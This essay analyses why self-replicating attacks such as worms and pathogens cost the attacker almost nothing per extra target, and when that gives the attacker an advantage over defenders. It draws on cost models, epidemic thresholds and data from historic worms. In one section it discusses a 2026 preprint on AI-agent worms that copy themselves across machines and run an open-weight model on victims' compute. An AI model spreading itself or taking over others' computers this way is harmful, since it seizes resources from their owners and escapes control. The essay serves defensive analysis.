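# Zero marginal cost in self-replicating attacks: when copying favors the attacker, and what puts a price back on each target

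## What does it mean that a self-replicating attack costs nothing per extra target?

A self-replicating attack spreads by copying itself from victim to victim. The attacker infects a few machines or people, and the copies spread from there. The argument that such attacks favor the attacker is that one release can reach millions of targets for the cost of reaching a handful, while defenders pay for every target they protect.

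A replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself using the resources of the hosts it reaches. A host is a computer, person or other system in which a replicator can run and copy itself. The use of the host's resources matters most for cost. The owner of a printing press has to buy paper for every leaflet, whereas a virus builds its copies out of the cell it has entered.

People make this argument about three kinds of replicator. A computer worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, without an operator acting on each one. A contagious pathogen, natural or engineered, spreads because each infected person's body makes more of it and passes some on. An AI agent, a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out its own next steps, becomes the third and newest kind once it can install copies of itself on other computers.

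### Fixed, marginal and average cost

The fixed cost of an attack is what the attacker spends once, regardless of the number of targets, to find a weakness and to write and test the code. The marginal cost is what one additional target adds to the total cost. The average cost is the total divided by the number of targets, and people easily confuse it with marginal cost because the two often fall together.

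If an attack costs $1 million and reaches 1,000 machines, its average cost is $1,000 per machine. If the same $1 million reaches 1 million machines, the average drops to $1. The marginal cost, which is the cost of reaching one more machine, is zero, because the attacker reached another 999,000 machines and the total stayed at $1 million. The average keeps falling as the attack grows, but it never reaches zero because the attacker still spent the $1 million.

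Suppose another attacker spends $900,000 on preparation and then $100 of work on each machine. At 1,000 machines, both attacks cost $1 million.

| | Total for 1,000 machines | Average | Total for 1,000,000 machines | Average | Each extra machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cost is fixed | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1 | $0 |
| $900,000 fixed, $100 per machine | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $100,900,000 | $100.90 | $100 |

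The second attacker's average cost also fell by a factor of about ten, even though the marginal cost stayed at $100. A falling average cost therefore doesn't show that extra targets are free.

An attacker deciding whether to launch will compare the average cost per target with what a typical target is worth. After launch, only the marginal cost matters. If each extra machine cost $100 to attack, it would make sense to skip any that would yield less, but when the marginal cost is zero, even a machine that yields very little is worth attacking.

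Each extra target costs the attacker nothing because the victims bear the costs of copying. A worm uses their electricity, processor time and network capacity, and a pathogen drains the patient's body as it replicates. The attacker still pays the fixed cost and the cost of the seeds, which are the hosts he infects directly. His marginal cost is zero only for the hosts infected after the seeds.

### By hand, by program, by replication

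Burglary is an attack that takes work on each target. In *Class Breaks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2017) uses the example of a mechanical door lock. Picking one takes skill and time, and success with it does not guarantee success with another of the same design. The thousandth door takes the burglar about as much effort as the first. Similarly, a team of hackers that spends months studying one company's network has to repeat much of that work to attack another company.

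Schneier's next example is the electronic locks on hotel rooms. An attacker who finds a flaw in the design may be able to make one key card that opens every door. If the locks are connected to the Internet, a program can open them all remotely, with no labor per lock. Schneier calls such a flaw a class break because it defeats a whole class of systems at once. Each lock still costs the attacker a little, since the attacker pays for the computers and connections used to contact it. Reaching ten times as many locks in an hour takes roughly ten times the equipment.

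A worm removes that remaining cost too. Each infected machine takes over searching and copying that the attacker's computers would otherwise do, and the machine's owner pays for it. The attacker could switch off his own computer after the first few infections and the worm would keep spreading. Its capacity grows with the number of victims, while the automated attack is limited to the capacity its operator has bought or rented.

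In practice, the automated attack and the worm can look alike because both have a very small marginal cost. They differ in who pays that cost, which matters most when each target takes a lot of work. Whose computer does the work hardly matters if an attack sends only a few packets of data per target, but it matters a great deal if each target takes an hour on an expensive processor.

### The claim about attackers and the claim about defenders

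The argument joins two separate claims. After the seeds, each further host adds nothing to the attacker's total cost, but it does add to the cost of defense, because somebody has to patch that machine or vaccinate that person. If the number of possible hosts is large enough, the defender therefore pays more than the attacker, however expensive the attack was to prepare.

An attacker can have no extra cost per target even when defenders don't have to protect each target separately, and the reverse is also possible. If a service with a hundred million users runs entirely on one company's servers, an attacker might use a single flaw to reach every account at no extra cost per account, but the company might also protect every account with a single fix. In a town where houses have ordinary locks, every household has to buy its own lock, but a burglar also has to break into each house separately.

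The claim about defenders depends on how spending on protection divides between shared and per-host defense. Shared defense, such as writing a patch or designing a vaccine, is paid for once and serves many hosts. Per-host defense, such as installing the patch or giving the dose, is paid for again at each host. Most protection has some of both, and "the defender" is usually many parties, including a software company, a health ministry, and a very large number of separate owners and patients.

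The argument's intended conclusion is an offense advantage, meaning that preventing an attack's harm costs the defender more than causing it costs the attacker. The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from international relations, where Robert Jervis proposed it in 1978 as a way to think about how likely states are to go to war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) explains that writers on computer conflict have since used it to mean relative spending, the extent of the damage, the power to coerce, or difficulty and inconvenience. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. Relative spending is the sense that matters for an argument about marginal cost, but it is hard to measure. In earlier work, Lohn and his co-authors found estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differed by six orders of magnitude.

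Lohn also reports that scholars have argued for decades over whether computer conflict favors offense, and that they lean toward yes without agreeing. He collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one. The offensive arguments include the attacker's freedom to choose the target and the moment, and the fact that one success may be enough, but zero marginal cost is not among them under that name. The argument from self-replication is narrower, because an attacker who has to work on every target by hand can still have all of those advantages.

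### Where the argument comes from

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and then its chief scientist, gave an early, accessible version of this idea in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (machines built at the scale of molecules) differ from earlier dangerous technologies because they share an "amplifying factor", the ability to self-replicate. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many".

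Joy's comparison implies that extra targets cost nothing, since a second explosion requires a second bomb but a second bot requires no second purchase, though he did not put it in terms of cost himself. His explicit point about resources concerns the fixed cost of an attack. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programs tended to need large-scale activity. He expected the new technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so that knowledge alone would put them within reach of individuals and small groups. He could be wrong about this and the marginal cost could still be zero, as with a pathogen that only a state laboratory could make.

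The essay is also a poor source on the danger of worms. Joy had spent much of the previous 25 years working on computer networking and knew that messages passing between machines create an opening for runaway copying. He thought this could be a nuisance that, at worst, disables a machine or takes down a network or network service. He feared copying that does damage in the physical world, and his picture of the danger from engineered organisms came from a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist releases a plague he created.

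Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, brought the vocabulary of fixed and marginal cost into the discussion of computer security. People sometimes credit a talk he gave in December 2001 with founding the economics of security as a field, although in *Security Economics* (2012) he called the story more complex. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he wrote that the first copy of a chip or a software package may cost millions while later copies cost very little, and that the marginal cost of producing information is zero.

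But Anderson wrote this about products for sale. He argues that low marginal cost is one of several features that push technology markets toward a single dominant firm, so companies hurry to be early and ship software before its security is finished. This explains why there are so many weak machines to attack. A worm is also software, so the point about marginal cost extends easily to attacks, but Anderson does not extend it in this paper or give a figure or formula for what an extra victim costs an attacker.

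Anderson argued that attack is easier than defense by imagining a large program with a million bugs, where finding any particular bug takes an average of a billion hours of testing. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who spends 10 million hours in that year will find about 10,000, which leaves only a 1 percent chance of finding the attacker's bug. Anderson gave these figures as 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but the correct ones, which follow from his own assumptions, make his point stronger. The defender's effort in this example goes into finding each bug, and it doesn't depend on how many machines run the program.

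Anderson made the claim about defenders more directly in a postscript he added after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He wrote that attackers have "a huge economic advantage" where they can strike anywhere and defenders have to defend everywhere. The modern argument is similar but not identical. Anderson's attacker pays for one strike and benefits from choosing where it lands, while a worm's author pays for one release and doesn't need to choose, since the worm may reach every vulnerable host.

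The paper also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect himself, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop his machine from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian was discussing floods of traffic from hijacked computers, but the same reluctance matters for worms, which also use each victim's machine to attack other people.

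By 2017 Schneier was treating the low cost of extra targets as a general property of software. He compared ordinary crime to burglaries and house fires, which strike a few homes in a neighborhood each year, and class breaks to floods and earthquakes, which strike everyone or no one. He also described a saving that was not apparent in Joy's bomb or Anderson's bugs. Once one skilled person has worked out an attack, that person can give the finished program to any number of people who lack the skill. This copying between attackers lowers the fixed cost for everyone after the first, and it doesn't require the program to replicate itself.

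The most explicit statement of the argument is in a recent preprint from the University of Toronto and other institutions, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). Guan and colleagues call the cost of compromising each additional machine a central concept in the economics of cybersecurity, and cite a 2001 work by Anderson for it. Anderson published both a paper and a textbook that year, and at least the paper does not contain the concept. Guan and colleagues write that traditional worms, such as the WannaCry worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, spread at "near-zero marginal cost". They put the attacker's marginal cost per new infection at zero for their own experimental worm, which generates a separate attack for each machine.

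Guan and colleagues attribute the zero marginal cost to stolen compute, meaning computing power taken from compromised machines and paid for by their owners. Their worm depends on a language model, and running a trained model (inference) uses computing power every time. The model is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are public and anyone with the hardware can run it. The worm can therefore run it on its victims' processors, and the attacker buys nothing after the initial deployment. They think this removes an old trade-off. Expert teams could tailor an attack to one system, but the time and engineering required confined them mostly to valuable targets. Worms could reach enormous numbers of machines, but only those with flaws the worms had been programmed to exploit. On their account, a worm that tailors its attacks using other people's computers would have an expert team's precision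 without its cost per target.

They infer a "destabilizing economic asymmetry between attackers and defenders" from the zero marginal cost, but this inference also depends on the claim about defenders. Their argument for that claim is mostly about how long patching takes. Patches for the flaw behind WannaCry had been available for months before the worm struck, but many organizations had not installed them. They argue that a worm that can exploit a newly published flaw within days could outpace patching at even more organizations, perhaps most.

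## When does a zero cost per target become an advantage over the defender?

Two cost functions are enough to check the step from a zero cost per target to an advantage over the defender. An attacker who reaches n targets pays

F + c·n

where F is the fixed cost and c is the marginal cost. A replicator is the case where c is close to zero. Defenders who look after M hosts pay

G + d·M

where G is the cost of shared defense and d is the cost of per-host defense for one host.

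Suppose a worm costs $1 million to build and nothing per target, and 10 million machines are vulnerable to it. Writing the patch costs $500,000, and installing it costs $5 per machine in staff time and interruptions. Protecting every machine then costs the defenders $50.5 million, compared with the attacker's $1 million. Their costs would be equal at 100,000 machines, and each machine beyond that adds $5 to the defenders' costs alone. If the worm cost $20 million to build, the break-even point would rise to 3.9 million machines, but defenders of all 10 million would still pay about two and a half times as much as the attacker.

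If the attacker has to do $100 of work on each machine, reaching all 10 million would cost $1.001 billion, about 20 times what the defenders pay. When the number of machines is very large, the fixed sums hardly matter, and the ratio of the defenders' bill to the attacker's approaches d/c. With d at $5, an attacker who pays even $1 per machine can't raise that ratio above five. It grows without limit only if c is zero.

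The two functions also count different hosts, since n is the number the attacker reaches and M is the number he could reach. Defenders don't know in advance which hosts a worm will find, and protecting all M costs them $50.5 million even if the worm would have stopped after 1 million hosts.

### What the attacker gets for each seed

Replication alone does not make the cost per target, c, zero. The cost also depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of new hosts that each infected host infects. If R is 0.5, a hundred seeds infect 50 more hosts, those 50 infect 25, and the spread soon dies out. Counting the seed itself, each seed produces an average of 1 + R + R² + R³ + … infections, or 1/(1−R) when R is below one. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) uses this formula for animal diseases that infect people but spread poorly among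 them. An attacker who pays s for each seed therefore pays s·(1−R) per target.

| R | Infections per seed | Cost per target if a seed costs $100 | Seeds needed for 1 million targets, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 | $100 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | $50 | $50 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | $10 | $10 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | $1 | $1 million |

When each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average, replication lowers the attacker's cost per target, but he still has to pay for more initial copies to reach more targets.

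Outbreak sizes vary widely around the average. In *Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics*, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky (2012) analyze the standard epidemic model, in which each host is susceptible, infected, or recovered and immune. A seed in this model infects nobody with probability 1/(1+R). At R = 0.9, that is 53 percent of seeds, although the average outbreak has ten infections. An attacker who plants thousands of seeds can expect a result close to the average per seed, but if the attacker plants only five, the result may be far from it.

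At R = 1 the formula breaks down, and the average outbreak grows with the cube root of the population. The cube root of 10 million is about 215, so a $100 seed would cost roughly 50 cents per target. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the scaling law leaves out a constant factor.

When R is above one, each seed can start a self-sustaining outbreak. One seed fails with probability 1/R, and k seeds all fail with probability 1/R^k. At R = 2, seven seeds give the attacker a better than 99 percent chance of success and cost $700. At R = 1.1, the same chance takes 49 seeds and costs $4,900. The attacker's spending then stops while the number of victims keeps growing, so the cost per target falls toward zero.

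The average cost per target keeps falling until hosts run out. In *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, simulated outbreaks in populations of 50 people end because many later transmissions go to people who have already had the infection. The share of hosts that a large outbreak eventually reaches, r, solves the equation r + e^(−R·r) = 1, which appears in *Solution of an infection model near threshold*. This share is about 18 percent for R = 1.1 and about 80 percent for R = 2. With R = 2, the $1 million worm would reach about 8 million of the 10 million machines, at an average of less than 13 cents each.

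The attacker has to pay again to reach the other 2 million machines, because by then four out of five attempts land on a machine that has already had the worm, and R has fallen from 2 to about 0.4. A new seed planted among the remaining machines produces about 1.7 infections, so the attacker pays roughly $60 per target.

All of this assumes that hosts are alike and that any host can infect any other. Worms that pick addresses at random nearly fit these assumptions, and *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* uses them to derive the classical simple epidemic model of worm spread. People are less alike, and Arinaminpathy and McLean point out that differences in how many others each person infects make an outbreak more likely to die out early. They add that large outbreaks tend to provoke distancing and public health measures, which would also raise the attacker's cost per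 target.

### How many hosts the defenders have to protect

The threshold at R = 1 also means that defenders can stop the spread without protecting every host. If a share v of hosts is immune, R falls to R·(1−v), and the spread cannot sustain itself once v exceeds 1 − 1/R. For R between 1.4 and 1.8, *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* calculates that immunizing 29 to 44 percent of a population is enough. *Resilience of Networks to Spreading Computer Viruses* (2024) applies the same idea to computers, with antivirus software as the vaccine.

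The table below shows this for a worm with R = 2 among 10 million machines, assuming that owners patch at random and the patch always works.

| Machines patched | Cost of installing | R after patching | Machines a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2 | 8 million |
| 25% | $12.5 million | 1.5 | 4.4 million |
| 45% | $22.5 million | 1.1 | 970,000 |
| 55% | $27.5 million | 0.9 | No large outbreak; about 10 per seed |

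Including the $500,000 for writing the patch, the defenders can stop self-sustaining spread for $28 million instead of $50.5 million. Reaching 1 million machines would then cost the attacker at least $10 million in seeds. The defenders save less against a faster-spreading replicator, since at R = 10 they have to protect 90 percent of hosts. The unpatched machines also remain vulnerable to direct attack.

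Partial protection can also deter attackers by making attacks unprofitable. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models a population of attackers and defenders in which more profitable strategies spread. An attack that costs c and brings in b when it succeeds becomes unprofitable once defenders block it with a probability above 1 − c/b. If a target is worth $100, that threshold is 90 percent for a $10 attack but 99.99 percent for a one-cent attack, which seems to make replicators almost impossible to deter.

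The formula treats the cost of an attack as fixed, but blocking a replicator raises that cost because each blocked copy can't spread further. If defenses block 55 percent of a worm's attempts, R falls from 2 to 0.9 and the cost per target rises from almost nothing to $10. An attacker who expects to earn $5 per machine would then lose money on every seed, even though 45 percent of attempts still get through.

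### Why a large ratio is not yet an offense advantage

Defense is worth buying when it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent, so the 50-to-1 ratio between the two bills is not enough to decide whether to pay. If the worm did $20 of damage on each of 8 million machines, the total loss would be $160 million. Patching everything for $50.5 million would then make sense if the chance of an attack were above about 32 percent. The attacker's costs affect this calculation only by changing the likelihood of an attack.

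If the damage were only $2 per machine, the total loss would be $16 million. Even the cheaper option of patching 55 percent would cost more than that, so the defenders would do better to accept the loss. This is a real offense advantage, because an attacker can cause $16 million of harm for $1 million and nobody can prevent it for less than $16 million. But the defenders' bill is the same as in the $20 example, so the ratio of the bills is the same in both situations.

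The ratio also counts all of the defenders' spending against one attack, though a patch blocks everyone who might use the flaw. If 20 groups had each spent $1 million preparing to exploit the same flaw, the comparison would be $50.5 million for the defenders to $20 million for the attackers. Backups and network monitoring also help against attacks that use other flaws. Only the share of their cost that belongs to a given worm should count toward an offense advantage, and that share is hard to estimate.

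In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton argues that any measure of the balance must include an operation's value to both sides as well as its cost. Her main case is Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear enrichment program. In a 2017 International Security policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran and set the program back by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence about how the Iranian centrifuges worked, most of which was not stored on computers. But she finds that both sides valued what was at stake far above their costs, so an attacker might still think such an operation worthwhile.

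Stuxnet could copy itself, but its value to the attackers came from damaging one set of centrifuges. Copying helped it reach them but did not reduce the work of learning how to sabotage them. Infecting another million ordinary computers would not have advanced the attackers' purpose.

### What happens when both sides spend more

The two cost functions describe a single level of protection. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how the balance changes as both sides invest more. They use a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for a given attacker investment A and defender investment D.

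Earlier writers often described the balance between attack and defense as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that a fixed ratio also implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, which need not be true. A wall along an entire border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the shorter wall.

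They replace the fixed ratio with two measures that can change as the defender spends more. One is the ratio of investments at which the attacker reaches a chosen level of success. The other is the attacker's expected success when the ratio of investments is held constant, for example when both sides spend the same amount.

Their model of computer attacks concerns zero days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users don't yet know about. A system contains N flaws. Each side finds flaws at random in proportion to its effort, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. As long as neither side has found them all, the attacker can expect to have A·(N−D)/N usable flaws. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

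| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides invest more in finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later the defender benefits, because few flaws remain that he hasn't found. Anderson's program with a million bugs is at the early stage, since the defender had found only 1 percent of them.

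Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the points to defend are places along a front. They name four conditions that are together sufficient for it. A fully defended point must stop the attack there, and enough spending must fully defend every point. At some lower level of spending, the attacker must be able to get through at one or more points. A breakthrough at any point must count as a meaningful success overall, and failure at every point as a failure.

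They doubt that missile defense meets the full-coverage condition. Even a ship with unlimited interceptors could not fill the air around it without the interceptors getting in each other's way. Adding missiles on both sides would therefore probably keep favoring the attacker.

The zero-day model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, observe that real systems rarely stop changing and that even a repair can introduce a new flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge this, and expect defenders to gain a decisive long-run advantage only if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. The model also treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated. If similar tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender does better than in the model.

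Murphy and Stone's main objection is that many defenders won't make the investment at all. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The others may have reasoned that they weren't worth an attacker's time, and Murphy and Stone think this was often correct when attacks needed scarce human labor. It's a poor assumption against a replicator, which can attack another firm without taking any more of its maker's time. A firm that leaves its machines unpatched also helps keep R above one for everyone else.

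Even where defenders respond, comparing the two sides at today's spending may not predict the outcome. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much an extra unit of AI investment helps an attacker with how much it helps a defender. It treats this ratio as only a local measure, because the eventual result also depends on costs and on how each side responds to the other. In its model, a defender's investment can raise the return on further attack.

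### Does a replicator fit this model?

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not model worms, and they leave attacks with pathogens to future work. They remark that running more copies of a program often costs very little, and treat this as one way technology can scale up investment. Whether this describes a replicator depends on how investment is measured. If it is measured in running copies, a worm's investment grows from a few to several million during one attack, while the defender's may not grow at all. The finding that growth eventually favors defense comes from cases where both investments rise together, so it doesn't cover such an attack.

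The attacker's investment in dollars hardly changes during the attack, but replication increases what each dollar achieves. Garfinkel and Dafoe would count this as a change in the contest success function. Their result is about changing investments under a fixed function, so it doesn't tell us which side a change in the function itself favors.

The zero-day model still works before release, when both sides are searching for flaws. Replication multiplies the number of machines the attacker can reach through each flaw he has kept. In the example with ten flaws, heavier investment on both sides cuts his expected number of flaws from 2.5 to 1.6. But if he could previously attack 1,000 machines through each flaw and a worm now reaches 1 million, he is still far better off.

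The pattern looks different if the points to defend are machines instead of flaws. The attacker's gains jump when he can afford F and a few seeds, rather than growing with investment over a long early stage. Once R is above one, he has already covered nearly every machine the worm can reach, so spending more gains him little. After that, defensive spending reduces the damage from the first patched machine onward, and it can stop the spread before every machine is protected. At R = 2, the spread collapses when half of the machines are immune.

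But the general model calculates success at each point only from the attack and defense at that point, whereas a machine's risk from a worm also depends on whether other machines have been infected. The model also has only one round. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds would usually leave the pattern unchanged, though they have not explored this in depth. The order of events matters for a worm, because a patch installed after infection can't stop copies the machine has already sent.

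*Attack, defence and contagion in networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) models an attack that is closer to a self-replicating one. A designer chooses a network and places defenses on it, then an adversary attacks, and attack resources that succeed at one node can move on to others. In a wide range of circumstances, the designer does best with a star-shaped network and all the defenses at its center. Those defenses protect every node, so most of the cost is shared. But the designer has to be able to choose the connections, and nobody can do that for the whole Internet or for human contact.

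*How do you defend a network?* (2017) proves that the best defense protects either a minimal set of well-placed nodes or every node. When the attacker's costs fall, the best defense doesn't always protect more nodes.

### The conditions for an offense advantage

A zero marginal cost gives the attacker an advantage only under four conditions. First, the spread must sustain itself, with R still above one after defenders have responded. Otherwise the attacker pays s·(1−R) for each target, which again limits the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's.

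Each additional target must also be worth something to the attacker. Whether he wants money, computing power or simply damage, if he can use only a few of the hosts he reaches, the rest gain him nothing. Murphy and Stone, citing Cormac Herley's work on how attackers choose targets, say that attackers prefer those where a successful attack is likely to be worthwhile.

A zero cost per target gives the attacker an advantage only if the exposure cost is small. Exposure cost is what the attacker expects to lose because an extra target may reveal the attack. Suppose a worm is worth $1 million to its maker while it stays hidden, and each new machine has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to its discovery. Each machine then adds an expected loss of $10, even though the attacker spends nothing to infect it. An attacker who wants immediate, visible damage may not care about this loss, but a spy probably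 would.

Finally, most of the cost of defense has to be per-host, so that d·M is large compared with G. In the opening example, installing the patch accounted for $50 million of the $50.5 million. If automatic updates cut the installation cost from $5 to 5 cents per machine, the total cost of protecting all 10 million machines would fall to $1 million, the same amount the attacker spent on the worm.

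## What did past computer worms cost their makers for each machine reached?

The average cost per machine is unknown even for the famous worms. Researchers have counted infected machines, and others have estimated the damage, but the studies don't report what the makers spent. The $1 million worm in these examples is invented. Records show, however, who supplied the machines and bandwidth once a worm was released, and often where its maker got the hardest part.

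### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red spread among Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours on July 19, with over 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. They used a network telescope, which is a large range of unused Internet addresses. Computers have no ordinary reason to contact these addresses, so one that does is probably running the worm. The method becomes unreliable after about 24 hours, because Internet providers reassign addresses and one computer can then appear as several. The Code Red count covers less than a day, so it is one of the firmer figures for any worm.

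The damage estimate is much weaker. Moore, Shannon and Brown mention an estimate of more than $2.6 billion for Code Red and its later strains, but they measured addresses, not losses. Divided among 359,000 machines, that is about $7,200 each, though the true average would be lower because the later strains infected other machines too. Even so, $7,200 is a lot for a home user to lose, and the worm mainly hit home and small business users.

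Slammer attacked Microsoft database software on January 25, 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They treat this as a minimum because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator made each copy probe only part of the Internet, and some infected machines never contacted the addresses they were watching. The study gives no dollar figure for the damage. Slammer carried no code intended to do harm, but its traffic overloaded networks, airlines canceled flights, and some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working.

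After about three minutes, the machines infected by Slammer were sending more than 55 million probes a second. Each probe was a 404-byte packet, so together they used about 22 gigabytes a second, enough to fill almost 1,800 connections of 100 megabits a second. An attacker using his own equipment would have had to rent all of that capacity to search the Internet that fast. Slammer's maker may have needed to send only one packet. The copies soon competed for bandwidth, which slowed the worm's growth, but the maker didn't pay for that congestion either.

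Free probing also made less common flaws worth exploiting. Before Slammer, a flaw shared by 20,000 machines or fewer looked unpromising for a worm that probes at random, because so few probes would hit a vulnerable machine. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Almost all of its probes would miss, but the attacker wouldn't be paying for them.

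The fixed cost was probably low as well. The security researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw in 2002, and much of the worm's code came from a published exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The rest of the code wasn't complicated, and the author made several errors in it. Code Red's maker also used a flaw that a security company had already announced.

### Mirai, WannaCry and NotPetya

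Mirai infected Internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers in 2016 by trying manufacturers' default passwords. Its makers used the devices to flood websites with traffic. A 2017 study by Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that Mirai peaked at about 600,000 devices and usually held 200,000 to 300,000. Infected devices searched for new victims and reported them to a server, but a separate program run by the operators then installed the malware. The victims therefore covered the cost of searching, but the operators still paid a little for each device, as in an ordinary automated attack.

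WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, used the same Windows exploit, which the US National Security Agency had developed and an anonymous group had published that April. Finding a serious flaw in Windows and writing a reliable exploit for it was the largest part of either worm's fixed cost, and US taxpayers had already paid for it. The worms' makers still had to write the rest of the code and release it.

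The figures for WannaCry and NotPetya are less firm than those for Code Red or Slammer. Guan and colleagues report "hundreds of thousands" of systems for WannaCry, which is an order of magnitude rather than a count. The worm brought in little ransom, and a researcher cut its spread short by triggering a kill switch in its code. Britain's health department later estimated that it cost the National Health Service £92 million, but that covers only one victim. Guan and colleagues put NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion, citing the journalist Andy Greenberg, who took the figure from a White House assessment.

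| Worm | Machines reached | Basis of the count | Damage estimate | Where the hardest part came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | Over 359,000 | Addresses seen in 14 hours | Over $2.6 billion with later strains; weak | A flaw already announced |
| Slammer (2003) | At least 74,856 | Addresses seen in 30 minutes | No total | A published exploit |
| Mirai (2016) | About 600,000 at peak | Addresses seen over several months | No total | Factory-set passwords |
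| WannaCry (2017) | Hundreds of thousands | Rough figure | £92 million for one health service | A leaked government exploit |
| NotPetya (2017) | No firm count | None | Over $10 billion; third-hand | The same leaked exploit |

None of these makers had to discover a new flaw to launch their worms, but that is partly because of which worms became famous. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, spent heavily on their own research.

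### Worms that travel in software packages

Since September 2025, a series of worms has spread through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages of code. The first, Shai-Hulud, hid in legitimate packages, searched programmers' machines for passwords and access keys, and republished itself inside other packages those programmers maintained (The Hacker News, 2025). Anyone who then installed one of those packages could become the next victim.

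Slammer's copies had to search for machines to infect, whereas a package worm spreads when people download it. The worm runs on the victim's computer and uses the victim's account to publish a new copy. The company behind npm pays to store and deliver that copy.

Researchers have mostly counted infected packages, which only carry the worm. Nobody has a good count of the machines it infects, which are programmers' computers and the servers that build their software. During Shai-Hulud's second wave, in November 2025, CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before* reported almost 500 infected packages and more than 26,000 exposed repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub in under 24 hours. Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025) reported 700 or more packages and explained that the worm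 was creating tens of thousands of repositories in the accounts of hundreds of users. The 26,000 repositories may therefore represent only hundreds of victims.

The wave of May 11, 2026 best shows how one of these worms grows. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. The attackers hijacked the automated release process of TanStack, a widely used set of JavaScript libraries, and within six minutes had published malicious files in 42 of its packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had documented 169 infected npm packages. That one break-in accounted for about a quarter of them, and the worm apparently infected most of the rest by copying itself. According to Akamai, a network and security company, the worm later spread to packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and OpenSearch.

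The next day, the worm's source code appeared publicly on GitHub, and Unit 42 soon saw copycat attacks. TeamPCP had already developed the worm, so anyone could now start from its finished program and avoid that fixed cost. Schneier described this same saving, which adds to the saving from self-replication.

Reports of how many npm packages the ChainDrop worm infected in August 2026 differ by a factor of three. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted more than 400, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* appeared the same day. The two billion installs in Muncaster's title are the packages' normal traffic, and a download can infect a machine only while the malicious version is available. In October, researchers caught an infected release of a package from the company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after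 publication, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). That package averages 12,000 downloads a week, or about 13 in 11 minutes. At two billion a month, the same 11 minutes would cover about half a million downloads, though many would be automated requests for an older, clean version.

| Date | Worm or wave | What researchers counted |
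|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Second Shai-Hulud wave | Almost 500 packages, or at least 700 |
| February 2026 | SANDWORM_MODE | 19 packages |
| May 2026 | Mini Shai-Hulud | 169 packages on the first day |
| August 2026 | ChainDrop | Over 400 packages, or over 1,300 |
| September 2026 | Return of an earlier Shai-Hulud worm | 4 package releases |
| October 2026 | Tensorlake release | 1 package |
| October 2026 | testmetest | 42 repositories with 11 owners |

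Woollacott (2026) reported the September case in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, writing that the worm had been absent for 111 days. The testmetest case shows how much a count can depend on who is looking. According to ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*, the security company SafeDep found 18 packages and thought the attackers owned all the affected accounts. JFrog, another security company, then found 25 package names and 42 genuine repositories, with activity going back to July.

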